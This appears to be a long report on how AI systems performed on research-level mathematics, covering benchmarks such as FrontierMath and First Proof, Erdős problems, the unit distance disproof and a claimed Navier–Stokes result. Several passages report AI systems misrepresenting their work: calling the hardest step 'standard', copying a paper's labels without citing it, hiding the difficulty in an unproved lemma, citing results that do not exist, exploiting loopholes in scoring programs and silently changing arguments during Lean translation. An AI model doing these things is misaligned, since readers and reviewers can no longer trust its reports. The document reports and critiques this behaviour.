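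The same cycle of attempts and corrections soon proved useful in research, at first with a person doing the checking. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, asked ChatGPT about an optimization method from 1983. Nobody had proved that the method always settles on the best value. Quanta Magazine reports that ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but some of their steps were correct and interesting. Ryu put those steps into the next prompt and threw out the rest. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later.

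## Tests made of research-level problems, November 2024 to autumn 2026

Several groups have written tests that require much more than the school-level mathematics used in the Olympiads. The best known is FrontierMath, which the research organization Epoch AI released in November 2024.

### FrontierMath's questions and scores

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath questions specially for the test. Of the first 300, about 20% were at undergraduate level (Tier 1), 40% at graduate level (Tier 2) and 40% at research level (Tier 3). A fourth tier of 50 harder questions followed in July 2025. Epoch AI has published only a few of the questions, as samples. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) counts 290 private questions in the first three tiers of the original version and 48 in the fourth.

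Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes how the test works. A model can reason and run Python for up to a million tokens. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the result. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a blind guess almost never succeeds.

When FrontierMath came out, no model scored as much as 2%. A month later OpenAI announced about 25% for o3. It became widely known only then that OpenAI had funded the test and had exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch AI apologized for the lack of openness. Seeing the questions could help a company choose its training data, even if it never trained on the questions themselves, but the advantage was probably small. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the best score in a single run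 at 29%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had both reached that score, although Google had no such access.

Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 on the test 32 times to see how many questions it could solve at least once. It solved 46%, but the last 16 runs added only 1.5 percentage points. All the models together had solved 57% across all their runs. Epoch AI guessed that more runs would never take this above 70%, and it allowed for errors in up to 10% of the questions.

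That allowance was much too small. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the questions. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 questions and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the test. Some questions that had seemed too hard for the models probably had wrong answers in the key.

The best score reached 40.7% at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who reviewed forecasts of AI progress that October. Part of this rise came from the corrections, which raised scores across the board, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Before the corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 47.6%, a self-reported figure listed by LLM Stats. If errors made a third of the questions impossible to get right, GPT-5.4 was already solving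 about 71% of the rest.

### How people do on the same kind of test

In 2025, Epoch AI organized a contest at MIT to find out what a good human score would be. About forty people, either exceptional mathematics undergraduates or specialists with graduate training, worked in eight teams. They had 4.5 hours for 23 FrontierMath questions, with internet access but no AI tools. The teams averaged 19%, and most scored between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, usually taking 5 to 20 minutes per question. Between them, the teams solved 35% of the questions, including all five that o4-mini solved.

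The difference between 19% and 22% is less than one question. The format also put people at a disadvantage, since no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields, and more time would probably have helped. In addition, 70% of the contest questions were at research level, compared with 40% of the full test. Adjusting for this raises the human score to about 30% for an average team and 52% for all teams combined. Epoch AI distrusted the adjustment because it would also give o4-mini about 37%, and o4-mini had scored 19% on the full test. Its best guess for people was still between 30% and 50%, a range the best model had entered by the end of 2025.

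*SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also compared models with people. Soohak is a set of 439 new questions that 64 mathematicians wrote for a South Korean government project. Its "challenge" set has 340 questions at graduate level or close to research, all with final answers. The models tested date from around the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro did best on this set, with 30.4%, while GPT-5 scored 26.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 10.4%. On an easier companion set, ranging from Olympiad to early graduate level, GPT-5 scored 72.2%.

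The best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, scored 13.9% on the challenge set. This score exaggerates the gap between open and closed models, because the designers screened many of the questions by checking that large open-weight models failed them.

The other 99 questions in Soohak are flawed, for example by a contradiction or a missing assumption, and the model has to notice. A simple example would be asking for the length of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 30. No such rectangle exists, because two sides that add up to 10 give an area of at most 25. The best model on these questions, the open-weight GLM-5, got 49.5% of them right. Giving models more computation raised their scores on the challenge set but not on these questions. This weakness matters in research because mathematicians often don't know in advance whether a question makes sense.

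Five teams of five people tried 79 of the Soohak questions, again in about 4.5 hours. Together they solved 50.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 60.8%. The best team, made up of mathematics undergraduates with Olympiad experience, beat a team of researchers with doctorates. Son and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the wide range of topics, which favor people trained for contests. So even a test with research-level questions may mainly measure speed and breadth.

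### What a final answer leaves out

Tests like FrontierMath and Soohak may also overstate research ability, because a model can often find an answer without being able to prove it. The answer to Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO, for example, was easy to guess but hard to prove. In research, the proof can be most of the work.

Each test question also has a definite answer that somebody has already found, so a solver can rule out many wrong approaches that a researcher has to consider.

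*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The best models scored only around 15% when they had to prove lemmas from recent papers, compared with about 60% on another test made of questions with checkable answers from recent papers. However, the marking on the proof test was very strict, and a single faulty step failed a proof.

### First Proof

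First Proof, the project that set the question about ε-light sets, requires complete proofs. In February 2026 its organizers gave companies and the public a week to try the first ten questions. Models solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. But nobody formally graded the proofs, and some were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much of the work the models had done. Scientific American reports that several entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues between models and people.

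The organizers therefore ran the second batch themselves. The rules in Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, were much stricter:

- The mathematician who contributed a question already had a proof of at most eight pages and had never put it online.
- Leading models had failed to solve the question in preliminary attempts of up to 30 minutes.
- Each system used only publicly available models and had 24 hours for all ten questions, with no human help.
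- Two or three specialists judged each proof without knowing which system had written it.

A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning ones the referee would trust a specialist to make without anyone checking them.

The third batch, in October 2026, allowed human proofs of up to twelve pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof scored lower than no proof, and a score of 0.5 counted as correct. The next table covers both rounds, and most of its entries are scaffolds.

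| Round | System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and others) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 or 7 | $3,186 |
| June | Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | Second place | $4,799 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, no scaffold | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fourth place | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 | $1,888 |
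| October | GPT-6 Astra, no scaffold | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | No figure |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | No figure |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | About $2,000 |

Sources differ on ProofCouncil's result in June. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) gives six and ranks the other systems. First Proof (2026) implies seven, since it describes the nine in October as two more than before. The scores for MerLean, Siege and Humanize come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege submitted nothing for five of the questions.

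Between June and October, OpenAI's model by itself went from five correct proofs to seven, while the cost fell by more than two thirds. In October, ProofCouncil's scaffold solved two more questions than GPT-6 Astra alone, for about $1,850 extra. Each test had only ten questions, and they were different each time, so a change of two could partly be luck. But every question in October was solved by at least one system, while three of the June questions were solved by none.

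One of the June questions shows what a passing proof can look like. Several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with the same probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads. The chance of that is 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so p = 0.4 fails.

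Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, the mathematicians who set the question, had proved the inequality for every p up to 10^−46 by connecting it to a known conjecture. ProofCouncil did not make this connection. It showed that the inequality fails for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and proved it for p = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It also proved the inequality for p = 2/k, for every whole number k from 6 up, with an argument that appeared to be new. All three referees recommended only minor revisions. Neither the mathematicians nor ProofCouncil settled every p below 1/3, which may be extremely hard.

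Models did best when a question resembled published work. Richard Schwartz had contributed a variant of his own theorem about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. Three systems solved the variant by adapting his proof, and two of them reused even the labels in his paper without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a person who copied in a similar way would have been accused of plagiarism. No system made substantial progress on a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes. 王 reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved questions were further from the literature, but not necessarily harder.

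This fits the view of Liang and colleagues that models recombine patterns they have learned, but recombination can achieve a lot. One system solved a question about a random heat equation by a method that the question's contributors had not used, and the referees were impressed.

The writing was much weaker than the mathematics. In June the systems often proved routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, calling it "standard". In October, First Proof judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition.

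### LemmaBench

First Proof needs about thirty referees for each round, whereas models do nearly all the work in LemmaBench. One model extracts lemmas from papers newly posted to the preprint site arXiv and adds the definitions they need. For example, "If F is reciprocal, then G is even" is unclear by itself. It becomes a clear and easy problem once the model adds that "reciprocal" means F(x) = F(1/x) for all positive x, and that G(t) = F(e^t). Another model then tries to prove the lemma, and a third judges the proof.

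| Test date | Best model | Lemmas | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | About 240 | 12.3% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 | 358 | 29.6% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 120 | 40.8% |

The table is weak evidence for the very fast progress that Peyronnet and colleagues describe. Its first two scores are both for GPT-5, so most of the difference between them may come from the lemmas or from changes in how the pipeline selected them.

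The results also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5 accepted 40.8% of its own proofs from May, while Gemini 3.1 accepted 65.8% of the same proofs. Mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs from the first round and agreed with 67% to 83% of the judges' acceptances, depending on the model. Mathematicians did not check proofs from the later rounds, so 40.8% is only a rough estimate. It is also a result for a model older than GPT-6 Astra.

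### Tests made of open problems

In January 2026, Epoch AI also launched *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a test made of questions that nobody had answered, and it expanded the test to 50 problems in July. Each solution is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. GPT-5.4 solved the first one, a question about hypergraphs that Epoch AI had rated "moderately interesting".

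*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes serious limits to this format. Most open problems require a general proof, not an object. Epoch AI also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. In July it removed two problems because its programs might have missed correct solutions.

Adamczewski and Bloom instead required Lean proofs or disproofs of 68 statements, which Bloom had chosen as the hardest and most interesting of the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per statement, GPT-6 Astra settled 3% and four other models settled none. A model can score low even if it finds an argument, because it may run out of money while building the theory that Mathlib lacks.

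Ordinary conjectures are much easier than these problems. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues took 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the unsolved ones to two stronger models. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. The median cost of an attempt was under $2.

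No experts checked the results, and some of the counterexamples were trivial. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. Of the counterexamples that passed the check in the first two rounds, about 60% were standard examples that a specialist would try early. A high success rate on random conjectures may therefore be partly due to how little work people had put into some of them.

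### School, university and research level compared

The table below lists the results at the three levels. Entries can be compared only within a row, and only loosely, because the questions or the marking often changed. The first column includes models from 2024 that were tested in early 2025.

| Level and test | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School contests, full proofs | Under 5% (USAMO 2025) | 83% (IMO 2025) | 100% (IMO 2026) |
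| University, final answers: MathSight | 36.9% (GPT-4o) | 45.4% (GPT-5) | No comparable figure |
| University contests, full proofs: Putnam 2024 | No comparable figure | 98% (DeepSeekMath-V2) | No comparable figure |
| Research, final answers: FrontierMath | 25% (o3) | 40.7% | 94% (corrected version) |
| Research, final answers: Soohak challenge set | No comparable figure | 30.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) | No comparable figure |
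| Research, full proofs: LemmaBench | No comparable figure | 12.3% (GPT-5, September) | No comparable figure (40.8% in May) |
| Research, full proofs: First Proof | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |

The evidence is weakest for university mathematics. The two scores from late 2025, 45.4% and 98%, differ so much mainly because the tests have little in common.

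## The first open problems solved, from program search to the unit distance problem

Language models contributed to open problems well before they could write research-level proofs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs rather than proofs, and another program scores what they produce.

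### Better constructions by rewriting programs

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding any of the other five lists would break the rule. For example, (2,2) can't be added because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3). Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set for each n, but they know its exact size only up to n = 6.

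The researchers wrote a simple program that builds a cap set one list at a time, always adding the list with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. They left the choice of priorities to FunSearch, which repeats three steps:

1. The language model sees two of the better priority functions so far and writes a new one.
2. The program builds a cap set with the new function and counts the lists in it.
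3. The system discards functions that fail to run or break the rule, and stores the rest with their scores.

The published results took about a million attempts. For n = 8, one function produced a cap set of 512 lists, more than anyone had found before. The model had no special training on the problem, and the scoring program filtered out its bad attempts.

People can also learn from the winning programs. In a related search, the researchers noticed that a successful function treated its 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They used this symmetry to build larger objects, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with n.

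FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite hundreds of lines of code at a time and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. It usually evolves programs that search for an object, giving each one a fixed time to improve on the best object found so far. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes one of its results, an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11-dimensional space, up from the previous record of 592.

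In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. By Quanta Magazine's count, it slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the team got comparable results in a day or two, often outside its own fields.

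This method needs a problem with a score, preferably one that rises gradually. Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four. The score can be the number of links minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. A network with one triangle then scores only slightly lower, so the search can still build on it. A proof with one false step is much harder to score usefully, because the error may be minor or may invalidate the whole argument. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), program search without a smooth score tends to stall or exploit loopholes in the scoring program.

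Even a successful search only shows that an object exists. The arrangement of 593 spheres doesn't rule out 594.

### Ten old solutions, a false start and problem 728

Many of the first attempts to prove new results with a language model used problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website in 2023, mainly for his own use. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the site had 1,105 problems by the end of October 2025, 685 of them marked "open". In practice, the label meant only that at least one mathematician had searched online for a published solution and failed to find one.

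That October, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the "open" problems. All ten solutions were already in the literature. Finding them was useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on solved problems, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve an open one.

In December, two amateurs started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2: Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics but left college early. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes their method. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make each problem seem easier. In a manual version of Huang and Yang's scaffold, Price then pasted the solution into a fresh chat and asked the model to check it, repeating this until he had something that looked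 workable.

They couldn't learn from this checking whether a solution was new. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, went better. Barreto announced a proof on January 4, 2026, but it answered only one reading of the question, possibly not the one Erdős intended. Two days later, after another exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro, Harmonic's Aristotle produced a Lean proof that resolved the problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls this the first Erdős problem recognized as solved autonomously by AI. A forum member with a good record of finding older solutions found none for this one. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows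 earlier human work.

Problem 1196 was more significant. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Barreto and Price published the solution in May with Terence Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others. Price says he can't verify such proofs himself, so the pair relied on mathematicians willing to check them. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) has now formalized the main theorems of the May paper in Lean, which provides a stronger check.

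### Two trials that counted the failures

Google DeepMind had meanwhile tried a whole list of problems at once. In December 2025 it ran Aletheia, its research system built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to the answers:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
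| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask | 50 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, among those 13 | 4 |

The other nine of the 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia found five of these solutions in the literature and seems to have rediscovered the other four. The count of new solutions fell from nine as people found older ones. Searching for earlier solutions took the mathematicians longer than checking the proofs. For instance, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered Problem 1089, but its authors seemed unaware of the problem.

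Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises for anyone who knew the literature. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

A second DeepMind team avoided some of the checking by requiring Lean proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 353 open Erdős problems that had been stated in Lean, and it solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The agent combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof and kept a pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranked.

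One of the nine, problem 125, shows how elementary the key idea can be. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets.

The answer is no, because some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number in A below 243 is 121, and the largest in B below 256 is 85, so sums of these smaller numbers reach only 206. Any other sum is at least 243, so the numbers from 207 to 242 are all missing. The agent's proof uses near-matches like this at larger and larger scales to thin out the sums. The problem had been open since 1996.

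Tsoukalas and colleagues later tried the same nine problems with a much simpler agent, in which Gemini wrote proofs and revised them using Lean's error messages. It solved all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simple agent with smaller models solved any. So the improvement in general-purpose models probably mattered more than the elaborate scaffold.

Many of the failed attempts looked better than they were. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the problem. It also relied on "established" results that did not exist. A reader might have missed either flaw in an ordinary-language proof.

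### What a list of successes leaves out

A list of solved problems can be accurate and still mislead readers about how reliable a system is. Aletheia produced four new solutions, but it also produced 137 wrong answers, all of which had passed its own check. Of the answers that people could clearly grade, about one in 15 correctly addressed the intended question, and one in 50 was new. Feng and colleagues point out that claims about AI "accelerating science" usually leave out the time people spend checking bad proofs and searching for earlier solutions.

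Dividing 13 by 700 doesn't give a fair success rate either. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the 13 include solutions found in the literature, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

The second team's reported cost of a few hundred dollars per problem can mislead in the same way, because it didn't include the cost of finding out which problems the agent could solve. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions.

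The amateurs' results are even harder to interpret without a record of their failed attempts. Tao described the models' results at the time as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Unreported failures make the proofs weak evidence of how a model will do on the next problem, though they don't make the proofs less correct.

### The unit distance problem

The problems solved so far had been fairly minor. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. In April, Bloom had put the conjecture on a list of ten major Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that all of Erdős's problems were trivial.

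The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n, because almost every point has four neighbors at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. In a grid with spacing 1, most points have eight others at distance √5, each a knight's move away in chess. That makes nearly 4n pairs, and dividing all the distances by √5 turns them into unit distances. The distance √65 gives nearly 8n pairs, because 65 can be written as a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². By choosing the best distance for each n, Erdős reached

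n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, for some constant c > 0. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proved upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, simplified the proof and got a δ of about 6 × 10^−38. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, soon raised it to 0.014. Even with Sawin's value, n has to grow by a factor of more than 10^21 before the guaranteed number of unit distances per point doubles.

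### How number fields give more unit distances

Number theory was already present in Erdős's grid. Write the point (a, b) as a + bi, where i² = −1. When a and b are whole numbers, these are called Gaussian integers. Among them, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 always gives a point at distance √65 from zero:

- (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
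- (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each further prime that factors like this, such as 17, doubles the number of points at the chosen distance. But the distance also grows, so the grid needs many more points.

The new construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. The Gaussian integers belong to one of many systems called number fields, whose "degree" measures their size. In the version by Alon and colleagues, the prime 101 splits into more factors as the degree rises, which gives more choices, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the degree.

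Two obstacles could cancel this gain. Some combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number in the field, and the numbers in the field may be too thinly spread. Both problems can get worse as the degree rises. Work by Golod and Shafarevich, well known to number theorists, gives an infinite sequence of fields in which they get worse slowly enough that the gain from the choices outweighs them.

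The numbers in each field form a regular grid in a space with as many dimensions as the degree. The final step projects the grid points in a region of fixed radius onto a plane. No two points land on the same spot, and many pairs land exactly 1 apart. To see why this beats Erdős's bound, suppose that a field of degree d gave 100^d points and 110^d pairs. If n is the number of points, the number of pairs would be about n^1.02 for every d, because log 110/log 100 is about 1.02. The true exponent is smaller, but it also stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

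In the companion paper, Sawin explains why mathematicians might have missed this. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to fix one larger field and let the radius grow. This gives the same bound as before for every field, so it gives no hint that a sequence of ever larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

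### What mathematicians made of the proof

OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model and had not built a scaffold for the problem. The model wrote the proof in one go, in ordinary language, and people later improved the presentation with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Two mathematicians at OpenAI checked the proof before outside experts did. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but did not report in its announcement how many the model failed to solve.

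Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He had at first spent an evening mistakenly believing that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He thought a proof would have required a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't claim that the model had done this.

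Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by how few hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another would be to try fields of increasing degree. He guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a closely related Erdős problem. But he doubted that this would protect human mathematicians for long, because people also find it very hard to discover proofs that need many hints.

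Tsimerman, who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, warned against calling the construction obvious in hindsight. There are many ways to set it up, and he thought AI might be able to explore such difficult territory for longer than people can without being overwhelmed. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the model's working, noted that it had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, even though most experts believed the conjecture. He saw the proof as evidence that models can have "original ingenious ideas".

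Melanie Matchett Wood was more cautious. She believed that the experts who wrote the companion paper could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time, but nobody had a reason to bring them together to look for one. She also criticized the model's paper for not properly citing closely related earlier work.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that models fail whenever a solution isn't close to something in their training data. Nobody had published a counterexample, and most people who worked on the problem had no reason to study towers of number fields. But the tools were already known, so the proof still fits Liang and colleagues' view that models recombine what they have learned, although many excellent mathematicians had failed to find this combination.

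A later experiment suggests that the discovery wasn't a fluke of one unreleased model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that arrived at the same central design after 15 rounds of work without internet access. But the people who ran it already knew the conjecture was false, so they knew the problem was worth the computation.

Bloom asked whether the proof had improved anyone's understanding, and his answer was "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful in this kind of geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. He and three other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers.

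### Why combinatorics and number theory came first

The early successes were mostly in combinatorics and number theory, partly because problems in these fields often need few definitions, which helps when a model has to work in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their agents did best where Mathlib is mature and where tasks break into manageable pieces. A single construction or counterexample can also settle many of the problems.

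Another reason is that mathematicians work differently in different areas. Daniel Litt, an algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, writes in the companion paper that many people in his area pursue long programs rather than separate problems, and that its well-known questions usually seem to need new theory. In May 2026 he thought AI had had minimal impact there. Erdős, by contrast, left more than a thousand separate questions, some of which had received little attention. A model can try them all, including those a specialist wouldn't spend a week on.

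The pattern also partly reflects where people looked. Bloom's website gave companies and amateurs a ready-made list of problems in these fields. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, lists 50 long-standing problems that such papers report resolving, and 14 of the problems are explicitly linked to Erdős. The survey treats these as claims rather than a definitive count of open problems solved.

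Most of the models' early successes were in combinatorics and number theory, but they also had some in other areas. The second DeepMind team gave its agent four open problems in algebraic geometry, and the agent solved two, one of which had been open for about 15 years. According to Liu, Aletheia also produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. These cases are too few to compare success rates between fields.

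## Major open problems solved, August to December 2026

In the months after the unit distance problem was solved, OpenAI and Anthropic solved many more open problems, including some of the most important in mathematics. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that it said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), the company used an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and each solution cost less than $2,000 at the token prices of an existing model. OpenAI also published Lean versions of the results, and had the model use its unpublished reasoning to reconstruct how it had arrived at each proof.

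Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If one attempt in ten succeeded, for example, the real cost would have been up to $20,000 per solution.

### Navier–Stokes: a fluid flow that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, and the question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI showed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that a flow that starts out smooth can, after a finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense.

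A much simpler equation shows how a singularity can form. If a speed y starts at 1 and grows at the rate y², it grows faster as it gets larger. The solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1. If friction subtracts y/2 from the growth rate, a speed that starts at 0.4 falls toward zero, but one that starts at 1 still becomes infinite, at about t = 1.39. The Navier–Stokes equations also include friction, called viscosity, and the question was whether it always prevents a singularity.

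The result disproves the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth by showing that one breaks down, which is enough to settle the problem. The official problem statement also allows an example in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Torres lists an incomplete proof from November for fluids with no outside force, which suggests that the September result didn't cover that case.

OpenAI's model had written the unit distance proof in one go. For Navier–Stokes, the company used thousands of agents, according to Conover's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026). TekCrispy's headline puts the number at 10,000 (*OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The search took 88 hours. The result is therefore good evidence of what a huge coordinated effort can achieve, but weaker evidence of what one model can do by itself.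 Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that two mathematicians disputed the credit and that OpenAI denied rumors about the proof's origins.

OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof of Navier–Stokes, but Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found that the two don't correspond. This can easily happen when a model translates a written proof into Lean. For example, a written proof might use a faulty symmetry argument to show that xy is at most 25 when x + y = 10. A model asked to translate it might use a sound argument instead, without noting the change. Lean would accept the result, and the theorem would be true, but the written argument would still be wrong. The Lean proof of Navier–Stokes therefore establishes the theorem but doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

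### The October release as a sample

The 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6 are the best sample so far of what a model can do with open problems, because OpenAI also said how many problems it had tried, roughly 4,000. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't give the number solved, and other reports differ slightly. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* says that the company sorted the results into 372 groups, one for each problem or family of problems, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results. By either count, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems.

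Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) published a breakdown of the release four days later, in *On mass-produced math*. The numbers marked "about" in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | About 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those tried |
| Fully solved | About 234 | 63% of the 372 |
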